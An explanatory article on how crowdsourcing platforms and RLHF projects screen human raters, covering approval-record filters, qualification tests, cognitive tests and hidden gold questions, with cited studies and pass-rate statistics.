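# Qualification tests and gold-standard questions for human raters in crowdsourcing and RLHF

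## What rater screening is and what it could measure

Rater screening is how crowdsourcing platforms, researchers and AI developers decide who may label their data and whose labels to keep. A rater is anyone paid to label, compare or score items, for example by marking product reviews as positive or negative, or by picking the better of two chatbot answers. The literature also calls raters workers, labelers or annotators. A screen is any single procedure that admits, keeps or removes raters, such as an entry test or a question with a known answer hidden among the real items.

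### What raters do

Crowdsourcing hands work to a large group of people through an open call. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) describes a basic arrangement in which a requester publishes a task on a platform, raters submit answers, and the requester or the platform checks the answers and pays. The requester usually knows little about the raters' skills or motives. Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best-known crowdsourcing marketplace for two decades, and much of the research on screening used it. It shut permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). AI laboratories tend to use specialised vendors instead, such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts (The Decoder, *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*, July 2026).

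Those laboratories need raters mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the simplest version into four steps. Raters see several outputs and rank them by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harm. If more than one rater judged the same outputs, the developer combines the rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any output. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model but still train on the same kind of comparison.

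OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in this way, with about 40 contractors whom it chose partly by a screening test. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

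### Why one rater matters

When three people label every item and the majority label is used, two good raters can outvote a bad one. If each rater is right on 80% of items and their errors are independent, a single label is wrong 20% of the time and a majority label is wrong about 10% of the time.

Overlap costs money, though, and many projects use little of it. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, found that some dataset creators use a single rater's label for most items and have several raters label only a subset, to measure agreement. They counted 91 agreement figures computed on a subset, and the median subset had 200 items.

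In RLHF, a rater's errors can also affect outputs that no rater saw, because the reward model learns from the ratings. The reward-model data for InstructGPT covered 33,000 prompts. If 40 raters split those evenly, with no overlap, each would judge the outputs for about 825. A rater who clicked at random would get about half of the two-way comparisons wrong, which mostly adds noise. A rater with a consistent bias, such as always preferring the longer or more assured answer, is probably worse, because the reward model can learn that bias and apply it to new outputs.

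### The screens, in the order a rater meets them

Klie and colleagues read 591 papers that introduced text datasets. People had labelled or written the text in 298 of them, and the percentages below refer to those 298 papers.

| Screen | How it works | Share of papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation filter | The platform offers the task only to raters with a good enough record | 26% |
| Qualification test | Candidates answer a small set of questions, and those who pass get the work | 18% |
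| Training round | Raters go through the guidelines and practise on examples | 18% |
| Gold questions | Items with answers fixed in advance appear among the real ones | 9% |
| Overlap with other raters | Several raters label the same items, and the project computes their agreement | 52% |
| Comparison with researchers | The project's researchers label some of the same items themselves | no separate count |
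| Removal | The project drops raters whose work stays poor | 13% |

The order is typical but not fixed, since a project can reuse gold questions as an entry test. The figures cover only what papers reported, and 52% reported no measure for selecting or managing raters. At most 9% described the full sequence.

The reputation filter comes first and depends on other requesters' judgments. On Mechanical Turk it used the number of a rater's submissions that requesters had approved and the percentage they had approved. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) found that requesters who set a minimum percentage generally set it above 95%. The percentage was a crude measure. According to CloudResearch's *Selecting worker requirements*, every rater's percentage showed as 100% until the rater had completed 100 tasks. Work that a requester neither approved nor rejected within 30 days also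 counted as approved, so a high percentage could partly reflect work that no requester had checked.

Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, tested how well approval percentage and number of approved tasks predict the quality of a rater's work. He recruited raters in fifteen bands defined by these two numbers and gave them two tasks with known answers: judging the sentiment of ten text samples, and marking every mention of two given entities in a 244-word document. Raters below 99% approval did poorly on both tasks, and fewer than a quarter of them reached the score he counted as a good effort on the entity task. The number of approved tasks was a less consistent predictor. Among raters at 99% or above, scores on the entity task rose with experience, but on the sentiment task raters in the middle of the experience range did worst. Each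 band had only about fifteen raters, so one person changes a percentage by almost seven points, and the smaller differences between bands are weak evidence.

Klie and colleagues summarise Kummerfeld's study as showing no clear relation between quality and either approval percentage or task count, but Kummerfeld calls the effect of approval percentage clear. His result also implies that the usual 95% minimum was too low to do much, since it would have admitted every band of raters in his study, including the bad ones. Requesters also commonly required 5,000 approved tasks, which Kummerfeld estimates from raters' forum posts took about two and a quarter months of mostly ill-paid work.

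On the study's entity task, 657 raters opened the page and left without submitting, and more of them came from the bands that scored well. Kummerfeld reads this as self-selection. Experienced raters may recognise work they would do badly and skip it, which protects their record. They may equally have decided that 60 cents was too little for a fiddly job.

Training follows the filter and the test. In *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021) describe training in which raters repeat practice questions until they reach a set standard. They also warn that the choice of examples can bias later labels. Klie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which more intensive training was associated with higher agreement among raters. Both effects could have the same cause, since practice may teach raters to judge items better or to give the answers that are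 usual in that project.

Gold questions test raters during the work by comparing their answers with an answer key. Mechanical Turk could score these questions automatically, but even one wrong capital letter made an answer a mismatch, according to Amazon Web Services' *Assignment Review Policies*.

Overlap requires no key. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same label, but two people who toss coins over a yes-or-no question will agree on half of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

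$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share to expect by chance. Two raters who agree on 80% of items where chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.6; the coin-tossers have a kappa of about zero.

Projects often use the same data to decide which raters to remove. They can look for raters who deviate from the majority, and Daniel and colleagues mention one project that treated anyone who disagreed with the majority more than 67% of the time as a cheater. This is sensible for easy items, but the majority may be wrong on hard ones.

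### Four things a screen might measure

A rater who gets through all this has shown something, but at least four different properties could be behind it.

- Diligence is reading the item and following the instructions, as opposed to guessing or rushing.
- Competence is the probability that a diligent rater judges an item of a given kind correctly.
- Agreement is giving the same label as somebody else. Researcher agreement is the share of items on which a rater matches the project's researchers; inter-rater agreement is the degree to which raters match one another.
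- Confidence accuracy is how well a rater's stated confidence matches the correctness of his or her answers.

A study by Kazai, reported by Hettiachchi and colleagues, drew a similar distinction between the first two. It sorted raters into five types (spammer, sloppy, incompetent, competent and diligent) and found that type correlated with accuracy. A sloppy rater and an incompetent one can have the same error rate, but training will help only the incompetent one.

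An example shows how the four differ. Suppose a rater with no medical background must mark a summary of a medical article as accurate or inaccurate. The article reports that a new drug halved the risk of stroke in a trial, from 2% of patients on the old drug to 1% of patients on the new one. The summary wrongly says that the new drug prevented strokes in half of the patients who took it, when it prevented them in about one in a hundred.

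A rater who has only diligence reads the article twice and checks the guidelines, but mistakenly takes "halved the risk" and "spared half of its patients" to mean the same thing. He marks the summary accurate and says he is 95% sure, as he does on every item of this kind, though he gets half of them wrong. The researchers and the other raters caught the error, so his answer differs from theirs.

A retired pharmacist in his place would catch this mistake nine times in ten if she read the text. But it is late, and she clicks "accurate" after five seconds and says she is certain. She is still competent, because competence here means a capacity, but her labels from that evening do not show it.

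Raters can agree without being careful or knowledgeable. A third rater skips the article, finds the summary well written, and confidently marks it accurate. Most of the other raters do the same, and the researcher who wrote the answer key missed the error too, so they all agree on the wrong label. Klie and colleagues point out that agreement shows a labelling process is reliable, which good labels require, but that a reliable process can still produce wrong labels.

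The fourth rater skims, guesses, and reports 50% confidence. Over a hundred such items, she gets about fifty right and agrees with the other raters no more often than chance. Her answers are worthless as labels, but her confidence matches her accuracy. A requester who saw it could send the items to someone else, whereas the first rater's 95% would give the requester no reason to do so.

Confidence accuracy has two parts, calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. A rater is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a rater's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones. A rater who says 70% on every item and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, because their confidence is the same whether they are right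 or wrong. A rater who says 99% whenever they are right and 90% whenever they are wrong has perfect sensitivity but poor calibration. Only the second rater's confidence helps identify which labels to recheck. Neither property can be measured from a single item, since even a calibrated rater is wrong one time in twenty when they say 95%.

All this assumes that there is a correct answer. The stroke summary has one, because it can be checked against the trial's figures. Many comparisons in RLHF do not, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that true labels for preference data often do not exist. What a screen can measure then depends on which of Coyne's three models describes the raters' role. If raters merely extend the designers' judgments to new cases, being competent just means agreeing with the researchers. If raters supply evidence about a fact, the researchers can be mistaken, and the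 dissenting rater may be the one worth keeping. If raters decide with some authority, as a representative sample of the public, there is little reason to expect them to agree, and a screen that removes dissenters makes the sample less representative.

Scores alone do not show which of the four properties a screen detects. A rater who correctly marks the stroke summary inaccurate may have read it closely and understood the risk figures. He would get the same point if he had guessed, or if he had remembered from the practice round that these researchers tend to plant errors in numbers.

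## Qualification tests taken before the work

A qualification test gives the requester a sample of how the candidate handles the task itself, which an approval record does not. Some researchers also ask candidates to estimate their own scores. How informative a pass is depends largely on how the requester designs the test.

### Choosing the items and the key

Drawing test items at random from the real data works badly when one answer is much more common than the others. Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, asked raters to look at images from cattle farms and say whether a balloon-like fetal membrane was visible behind a cow. Only 372 of their 2,000 images showed one. With ten images drawn at random and a pass mark of eight, a rater who clicked "no" every time would have passed about 72% of the time. They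 instead chose five images with a membrane and five without, so a rater who always clicked "no" would score five and fail.

Balancing the items makes the score harder to interpret, though. A rater who misses half of the membranes but never reports one that isn't there would average 75% on the balanced test and 91% on the full set of images. Whether that rater is good enough depends on how much the missed membranes matter to the requester.

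The requester also has to write the answer key. Morinaga and colleagues labelled all the images themselves. *RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can foresee car crashes, arson and similar incidents from the moments before they happen, and its key has to state when the warning signs begin. Three researchers labelled 60 videos independently and then discussed their disagreements. In one video, a car drifted gradually toward the next lane. Some of the researchers thought the warning began with the first slight drift, and others thought it began when the car came near the vehicle beside it. They settled on the earliest point at which a reasonable observer would see an increased risk, rewrote the guidelines, and eventually reached 96% consensus.

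A key made in this way contains conventions as well as facts, so a candidate who starts the clock two seconds later than the key does may still have seen the danger. The key may also contain mistakes. If it is wrong on one item in ten, a candidate who judges every item correctly scores only 90%.

### Length, pass mark and retakes

Suppose that a rater has the same probability $p$ of answering each question correctly, and that the answers are independent of one another. The probability of getting at least $m$ of $n$ questions right is

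$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

On a ten-question test with a pass mark of eight, a rater who is right 70% of the time passes in about 38% of attempts, and one who is right 90% of the time passes in about 93%. The table shows the same calculation for other tests.

| Test | Right 50% of the time | Right 70% | Right 80% | Right 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
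| 8 of 10 | 5% | 38% | 68% | 93% |
| 9 of 10 | 1% | 15% | 38% | 74% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 24% | 63% | 96% |
| 40 of 50 | under 0.1% | 8% | 58% | 99% |
| 8 of 10, up to three attempts | 16% | 76% | 97% | over 99% |

A short test keeps out most people who guess on yes-or-no questions, but it is poor at separating mediocre raters from good ones. Raising the pass mark from eight to nine out of ten excludes more mediocre raters but also turns away about a quarter of those who are right 90% of the time. A longer test reduces both kinds of error. The standard error of a score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many questions. For a rater who is right 80% of the time, it is about 13 percentage points on ten questions and 6 points on fifty.

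The share of strong raters among those who pass also depends on who applies. Suppose 80 of 100 candidates are right 70% of the time and the other 20 are right 90% of the time. About 31 of the weaker group and 19 of the stronger group pass the ten-question test, so most of the people hired are from the weaker group. On the fifty-question test, about 6 of the weaker group and 20 of the stronger group pass.

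Retakes undo much of the screening. With three attempts at the ten-question test, 76% of raters who are right 70% of the time will pass, assuming the questions are new each time. If candidates see the same ten questions again, especially if they learn which of their answers were wrong, they may pass only because they remember the questions.

Barring retakes avoids this, but it permanently shuts out the 7% of very good raters who fail by bad luck. A longer test with one retake on new questions is probably better if the requester can write enough questions. If passing requires 40 correct answers out of 50 and raters get two attempts, about 15% of those who are right 70% of the time would pass, still far fewer than would pass a single ten-question test.

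### Does the test have to match the work?

Morinaga and colleagues expected a test to work best when its questions came from the same task as the real work. They compared the easy membrane task with a harder one, in which raters decided whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, put the image into one of four categories. To pass, raters had to get at least eight of ten images right on the easy test and at least five of seven on the hard one.

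The researchers invited people who passed either test to one of the two tasks, which gave four combinations. For two more conditions, they recruited Mechanical Turk "Masters", raters whom Amazon had given a badge without publishing clear criteria. They also ran each task without screening raters. Three raters labelled each image, and the researchers combined their labels with a vote that gave more weight to raters who seemed more accurate. The table shows how often the combined label matched the researchers' own, with the number of raters in brackets.

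| Raters | Membrane task (easy) | Mounting task (hard) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No screen | 91.3% (194) | 64.5% (40) |
| Masters badge | 94.4% (24) | 52.8% (26) |
| Passed the easy test | 93.2% (26) | 71.7% (17) |
| Passed the hard test | 96.4% (16) | 76.1% (19) |

Raters who had passed the hard test did best on both tasks, even though that test didn't match the easy task. Morinaga and colleagues suggest that the tests may have measured something general, such as how diligently people answer questions, rather than skill at a particular task.

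That is plausible, but two other explanations also fit. The hard test may have been better at stopping guessers. It had five possible answers per image, so someone picking at random would pass about one time in 200, compared with one in 18 on the easy test. Or the hard test may have measured competence, since both tasks involve looking closely at rather poor pictures of cows. Practice could explain part of the gain when the test and the task matched, but not why people who had passed only the easy test beat unscreened raters on the hard task.

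The gains on the easy task are also smaller than they look, or at least start from a high baseline, because a rater who always clicked "no" would have matched the researchers on 81% of the membrane images.

The most surprising result is that the Masters did worse than unscreened workers on the hard task. The exact figure may not be reliable, though. The researchers based their significance tests on thousands of labels, but each screened group had only 16 to 26 people on the easy task and 17 to 26 on the hard one. A few Masters who misread the four categories could have lowered the whole group's accuracy. Still, the badge clearly didn't guarantee good work on an unfamiliar task.

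### General cognitive tests

If a test on one task can predict how well raters do another, a requester might test general mental ability instead of using task-specific questions. The requester would then not need to write a new test and answer key for every project.

In *CrowdCog*, Hettiachchi, Van Berkel and colleagues (2020) gave raters five short tests of executive function, the ability to suppress impulses, hold things in working memory and switch between rules. In the Stroop test, for example, the word "blue" appears in green letters and the rater must respond to the colour of the letters. In another test, letters appear one at a time and the rater must say whether each matches the one shown three steps earlier. Trials in four of the five tests expired after 3.5 seconds, which makes it hard to pause or look anything up.

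In an earlier study of 102 raters, the group found that scores on such tests correlated with accuracy on ordinary crowdsourcing tasks. *CrowdCog* applied this finding live on Mechanical Turk. A statistical model predicted each rater's accuracy from the test scores, and the system assigned a task only to raters with a predicted accuracy above 50%. The study included 574 raters across five conditions, and the table shows accuracy in three of them. The approval-record filter required 1,000 completed tasks and at least 95% approval.

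| Task | No screen | Cognitive tests | Approval record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging the sentiment of sentences | 58.3% | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| Counting infected blood cells | 57.8% | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| Identifying items in paintings | 65.0% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| Transcribing old handwriting | 69.5% | 70.3% | 84.7% |

The cognitive tests did better than no screening by 0.8 to 24.6 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives the range as 5% to 20%. The overall difference between the tests and the approval filter was not statistically significant, and on transcription the filter did better by 14 points. The filter's 95% minimum approval rate worked better here than Kummerfeld's results would suggest, but the unscreened raters in this study could have had any approval record or none, so the filter had more raters to remove.

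It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from the cognitive scores. Of the 239 raters who started in the condition that assigned work by score, only 63 got a task. Most of the others left after one session of two tests. The people who remained had either scored well early or been willing to take more tests, and patient people may do better work whatever their scores. Hettiachchi and colleagues also combined this group's answers with those of raters who had chosen a recommended task in another condition.

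Testing was also expensive. The researchers estimated that three answers per question from screened raters were more accurate than nine from unscreened ones, at about the same total cost of $48. With screening, roughly two thirds of the money went to the cognitive tests. The cost per label would fall in a bigger project, and unlike the approval record, cognitive tests work for newcomers, who have no record yet.

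The Cognitive Reflection Test has a narrower aim, which is to check whether people can resist an obvious but wrong answer. In a typical puzzle, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and people must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. For *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets*, Vercammen, Marcoci and Burgman (2021) gave a four-question version, along with other reasoning problems, to 95 members of online survey panels. Thirty-five passed by getting at least two of the four questions right.

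The other problems included four syllogisms in which logic and common sense gave different answers, such as an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. On average, people got only 36% of these right. Majority voting makes this worse, because it helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If each voter independently has a 36% chance of being right, the majority of three voters is right about 30% of the time, and the majority of 25 voters less than 10% of the time.

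Vercammen and colleagues found the same pattern when they drew random groups of up to 25 from their participants and took each group's most popular answer. On the syllogisms, larger groups did worse without screening but better when drawn only from the 35 participants who had passed. On nine other problems, covering topics such as sample size and the gambler's fallacy, both kinds of group improved with size, and the screened groups did better on eight.

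Passing also predicted performance after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and estimated intelligence. It explained a further 7% of the variation in scores on the nine problems and 14% on the syllogisms. The test therefore measures more than intelligence, though not much more on the nine problems.

The study was exploratory, and the researchers, who had set out to examine group size, added the screening analysis later. Each group of 25 screened people came from the same pool of 35, so the thousand random draws are weak evidence of how a different 35 would have done. The screening puzzles also closely resemble the problems on which they predicted performance, and it is unknown whether they would pick out better raters of chatbot answers. The test is interesting here because it rewards people who notice that their first answer is wrong, but it scores only the final answer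 and does not measure how sure they are.

### Two tests from 2026

RiskCueBench used a very strict entry test. Candidates on Mechanical Turk labelled 50 of the videos that the researchers had labelled themselves. To qualify, they needed more than 98% agreement with the experts on whether each video showed a risk, and more than 90% on the timestamps and written descriptions of the warning signs. Seven people remained for the final work.

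Because 49 out of 50 is exactly 98%, the rule, taken literally, would admit only perfect scores on the risk labels. A rater who agrees with the experts 95% of the time would pass about 8% of the time, and one who agrees 99% of the time would still fail about 40% of the time. If the test included a video on which the three experts had not reached consensus, a good candidate could fail for agreeing with one of them.

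Such a test selects partly for luck, as these figures show, and probably in good part for attention and knowledge of the guidelines. Before the crowdsourcing began, Luo and colleagues gave two undergraduates three hours of training and had them label 20 videos. Both matched the experts on every risk label. This suggests that the labels were fairly easy for anyone who had learned the rules, and that the challenge was to apply them 50 times without a mistake. The pass mark directly measures agreement with the researchers, which is reasonable for a benchmark that needs everyone to start the clock at the same moment. In a random sample of the raters' later work, every risk label matched that of internal experts.

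The drawback is that the finished dataset of 1,648 videos depends on seven outside raters and some internal ones, all using the same conventions. If those conventions are wrong about, for example, which crowd behaviour signals danger at a protest, none of the raters is likely to disagree.

Mondal, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Talk Doesn't Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!*, used a more lenient test for a different purpose. They had raters watch a video made from a scientific paper and then answer questions about the paper, to measure how well the video explained it. Raters who already knew more of the background would do better whatever the video was like. To reduce this effect, the researchers wrote ten screening questions for each of their 20 papers, covering what a viewer needed to know beforehand but not the paper's own contributions. A rater had to get seven right to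 judge videos about that paper.

Someone who is right half the time has a 17% chance of passing such a test, and so could expect to qualify for three or four of the 20 papers by trying them all. Testing for each paper separately still makes sense, because a rater who knows about machine translation may know nothing about protein folding.

But this screen also removes some of the most informative raters. Some of the study's videos deliberately left out background that a viewer needs. Raters who had just shown that they knew this background are least likely to feel its absence, so the results may understate how much the omission harms ordinary viewers.

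### The case against entry tests

In *POQue*, Vallurupalli, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) collected descriptions of how short stories end and what changes for the people in them, without requiring candidates to pass a test first. They reasoned that the stories were about everyday events and needed no expert knowledge. They also thought that although a test can keep out spammers, it may exclude capable people who misunderstand the task at first and would improve with feedback.

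The researchers required raters to have an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 approved tasks, and to report their location as one of five English-speaking countries. They then read each rater's first 10 to 30 submissions, sent comments, and paid bonuses for the time this took. The final dataset has 7,772 annotations from 163 people. The researchers removed another 26 people, of whom 10 had made no honest effort and 16 had tried but still did not follow the instructions after repeated feedback.

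The statistics of testing strengthen this objection. The table of pass rates assumes that mistakes are independent, but mistakes caused by a misunderstanding are not. A candidate who thinks that "ending" means the last sentence of the story will make the same mistake on every item where the two differ. Lengthening the test from ten questions to fifty will not help her pass, but one sentence of feedback might fix the problem completely.

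Vallurupalli and colleagues still screened people, however, because their filter shut out all newcomers, including capable ones. Their early checks also served as a test, often a longer one than the tests they decided against, though candidates were paid and received comments while they took it. Someone had to read 10 to 30 submissions from each of 163 raters, or about 1,600 to 4,900 in total, although some raters will have stopped before reaching ten. A small research group can do this for 8,000 annotations, but it would be much harder for a project with thousands of raters.

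Other raters later scored a random 1,545 of the annotations, and 1,196 (77%) averaged at least the midpoint of the scale on every check. Vallurupalli and colleagues had no comparison group that took an entry test, so the results don't show whether a test would have produced better annotations, or how many of the raters who improved would have failed it.

Daniel and colleagues treat selecting good raters and training them as separate strategies for improving quality, and a requester can use both. The requester could explain the task, give candidates feedback on some paid practice items, and then set a test with new questions. Candidates who had misread the instructions would have a chance to find out before the test. The 16 people who never managed to follow the instructions in *POQue* would probably still fail, but they would fail after one practice round, and the researchers would not have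 to keep correcting them by hand.

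## Hidden questions with known answers during the work

A rater can pass an entry test and then get tired or start rushing during the real work. Gold questions hidden among the real items let the requester keep checking their work.

### How the check works

The requester first needs a set of questions with reliable answers. *SemStyle* (2018) generated image captions in different styles and had raters on the CrowdFlower platform judge them. The researchers labelled a few clear cases themselves to use as gold questions, and revised or removed those that raters consistently got wrong. They then added questions on which three raters had all given the same answer.

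Treating an answer that three raters agree on as correct is a cheap way to get more gold questions. But if all three made the same mistake, a fourth rater who answers correctly will lose a point.

Taking gold answers from an existing dataset is also risky. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) checked 160 examples from each of four text datasets and found that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong. People reviewed only the labels that language models disagreed with, so the true rates may be higher.

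The requester then inserts the gold questions at random among the real items. In *Assessing the Quality of Sources in Wikidata Across Languages*, Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021) asked raters whether web sources supported the claims in Wikidata, an open database. Two of the six sources in each task were gold. To keep raters from seeing the same gold question twice, the researchers estimated how many tasks one person was likely to do and calculated that using 45 of the 385 sources in each language as gold would give a 90% chance of no repeats. CrowdFlower never showed a rater the same gold question twice, so the size of the gold set limited how much work one rater could do.

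The system keeps a running score of each rater's answers to the gold questions. In *Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images* (2016), raters labelled microscope images of stained tissue. They had to pass a quiz at the start and then stay at or above 60% on the gold questions. The minimum in *SemStyle* was 70%.

Enforcing the minimum after only a few gold questions can exclude accurate raters by chance. Suppose a rater is right on 85% of gold questions and the minimum is 70%. If the requester checks the score once, after 20 gold questions, the rater has about a 2% chance of being below the minimum. If the requester checks after every gold question from the fifth onwards, the chance of falling below it at some point rises to about 28%, mostly because two early mistakes are enough. The researchers in the tissue study waited until a rater had reviewed 20 images before calculating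 the score they used for filtering.

Some systems warn raters before removing them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study by Le and colleagues in which raters with low scores were first told to reread the instructions, and were blocked only if they didn't improve. A warning helps a rater who has misunderstood something, and does little harm if the rater is just careless.

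The requester must also decide what to do with the labels that a removed rater has already submitted. In their survey of task assignment, Hettiachchi and colleagues mention the option of discarding all labels from raters who appear to be malicious. That makes sense for someone who clicked at random from the start, but it wastes good labels if the rater did 300 items well and then got tired. In that case, the requester could discard only the labels submitted after the rater's score began to fall.

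The other option is to keep the labels but give them less weight. For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the best weight for a rater with accuracy $p$ is proportional to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A rater with 85% accuracy gets a weight of 1.73 and a rater with 60% accuracy gets 0.41, so one of the first kind can outvote four of the second. Weighting needs no cut-off, but the requester still has to know each rater's accuracy.

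### How many gold questions are enough

A common rule of thumb is that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a rater provides. It comes from Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, who studied numerical estimates such as prices. In their simplest model, each rater has a constant bias, such as always guessing too high, plus some random noise. The requester estimates the bias from the gold questions, subtracts it from the rater's other answers, and averages the corrected answers from all the raters. The expected squared error of that average is

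$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right), \qquad r=\frac{m(\ell-k)}{n}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $k$ is the number of gold questions each rater answers, and $r$ is the number of raters who judge each real item. There are $m$ raters and $n$ real items, and each rater answers $\ell$ questions in total.

More gold questions reduce the $1/k$ term, which comes from not knowing each rater's bias exactly. But each gold question replaces a real one, which lowers $r$. The error is smallest when $k$ is about $\sqrt{\ell}$.

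For a rater who answers 400 questions, the rule gives 20 gold questions, and the exact formula gives 19. With 10 or 40 gold questions, the error would be only 2% to 3% higher than the minimum, but with 5 it would be 10% higher and with 100 it would be 22% higher. The best number goes up if raters also differ in how noisy they are. A version of the model by Liu and colleagues that includes differences in both bias and noise gives 32 gold questions out of 400.

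The total of 400 includes the gold questions. Summaries of the rule tend to leave this out, though it makes little difference at this size. More importantly, they tend to leave out that the rule optimises the accuracy of the pooled answers. It wasn't designed for deciding whether to remove a particular rater, which requires many more gold questions than the rule gives.

Suppose a rater gets 17 of 20 gold questions right, or 85%. The standard error is

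$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{20}} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, using a formula that works better than the usual one for small samples, runs from about 64% to 95%. The rater could be mediocre or excellent. To know the accuracy to within five points either way, the requester would need about 200 gold questions, which is half of the rater's work.

*Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2013) compares a rater who gets one of three tasks wrong with another who gets 10 of 30 wrong. Both have an estimated error rate of one third, but the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 79% for the first rater and from about 19% to 51% for the second. If the job needs 90% accuracy, it would be reasonable to remove the second rater, but the first may just have been unlucky.

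Requesters need fewer gold questions if they also score raters by how well they agree with one another on the real items. In an idealised case with as many raters as items, Liu and colleagues find that the best number of gold questions is about $\ell/\sqrt{n}$, where $\ell$ is the number of answers per rater and $n$ is the number of items. With 400 answers per rater and 10,000 items, that is four. They also cite earlier studies in which scores based on agreement were much better than raters' own assessments of their reliability.

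However, the saving depends on the statistical model being right. If most raters share a misconception, the method will treat it as correct and give lower scores to those who don't share it. Gold questions are most useful in this situation, provided that whoever wrote the answer key didn't share the misconception.

### Generating gold questions by program

Writing hundreds of gold questions by hand is slow, and small sets become less useful as raters see the same questions again. Oleson and colleagues proposed programmatic gold as a solution in 2011. Software takes items that are known to be correct and alters them in known ways. In the medical summary example, a program could swap the names of the two drugs in an accurate summary. The requester would then know that the right answer for the new item is "inaccurate" without anyone having to label it. According to Hettiachchi and colleagues,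 the study indicated that this method could let requesters use a higher proportion of gold questions and get high-quality data without paying more.

The program can also target common mistakes. If many raters overlook swapped names, the requester can generate more items of that kind to warn or train them. But a program can only produce errors that someone has thought of, and artificial errors may look different from natural ones. A rater who learns to spot swapped drug names may still miss a summary that confuses relative and absolute risk. The score then measures how well the rater finds planted errors, which may differ from how well he finds real ones.

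### Choosing the difficulty

In *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision*, Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) point out that requesters can't expect perfect scores on difficult gold questions, such as identifying bird breeds. They cite work by Larlus and colleagues on choosing questions for such tasks. Gold questions should be hard enough that raters don't spot them, but easy enough that a wrong answer is evidence that the rater wasn't trying.

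Easy questions are useful for detecting inattention. Almost anyone who looks at the item gets it right, so several mistakes are strong evidence of rushing or guessing. But they can't distinguish between two attentive raters of different skill. Suppose both are right on 98% of easy items, but one is right on 90% of hard items and the other on only 55%, barely better than a coin toss. Their scores on easy gold questions will be the same on average. If 30% of the real items are hard, the first rater will be right about 96% of the time overall, and the second about 85%.

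Hard gold questions can reveal this difference, but they also penalise careful raters. A diligent rater who gets 60% of the hard questions right will probably fall below a 70% minimum, even though the other available raters may do no better. Warning her to pay more attention won't help, because she already was.

Disputed questions are worse because a rater loses points for giving a defensible answer that the requester didn't have in mind, and careful raters may be the ones who notice that answer. Amaral and colleagues dealt with this by writing a set of acceptable answers for each gold question. This removes unfair failures but makes the question less informative, since a guesser is also more likely to pass.

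Gold sets tend to get easier over time because of how requesters usually maintain them. When many raters miss a question, as happened in *SemStyle*, the answer key may be wrong or the question may just be hard. Deleting all such questions removes the errors in the key, but also the questions that would have identified the most competent raters. Adding questions on which everyone agrees also makes the set easier.

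A requester could keep both easy and hard questions and score them separately, requiring a high score on the easy ones but not automatically removing raters for low scores on the hard ones. The difficulty is again the small number of questions. If 20 gold questions are split into two groups of 10, a 60% score on the hard group has a standard error of about 15 points. The requester would probably need several weeks of a rater's work, or a much larger share of gold questions, to learn anything useful about that rater from the hard group.

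### Showing raters the answers

Gold questions can also train raters. With visible gold, raters see the correct answer just after they submit their own, though they don't know in advance which items are gold.

Hettiachchi and colleagues tested this by having raters on Mechanical Turk draw a box around every face in a photo, a task that gets tiring. The 140 photos had one to 14 faces each. For each face, the score was the area shared by the rater's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. A missed face scored zero. After a gold photo, raters saw the correct boxes next to their own, along with their accuracy and the number of faces they had missed.

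The researchers gave each condition to a separate group of raters. The table shows the average scores.

| Condition | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No visible gold | 73.7 |
| All gold photos at the start | 75.5 |
| One photo in five, throughout | 75.5 |
| Frequent at first, then one in 20 | 75.7 |
| One photo in five, with a bonus for good scores | 74.7 |
| Improved version | 79.3 |

In the first three visible-gold conditions, raters got a warning that they could lose future work if they scored poorly, but the researchers didn't block anyone. The bonus condition replaced this warning with extra pay, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

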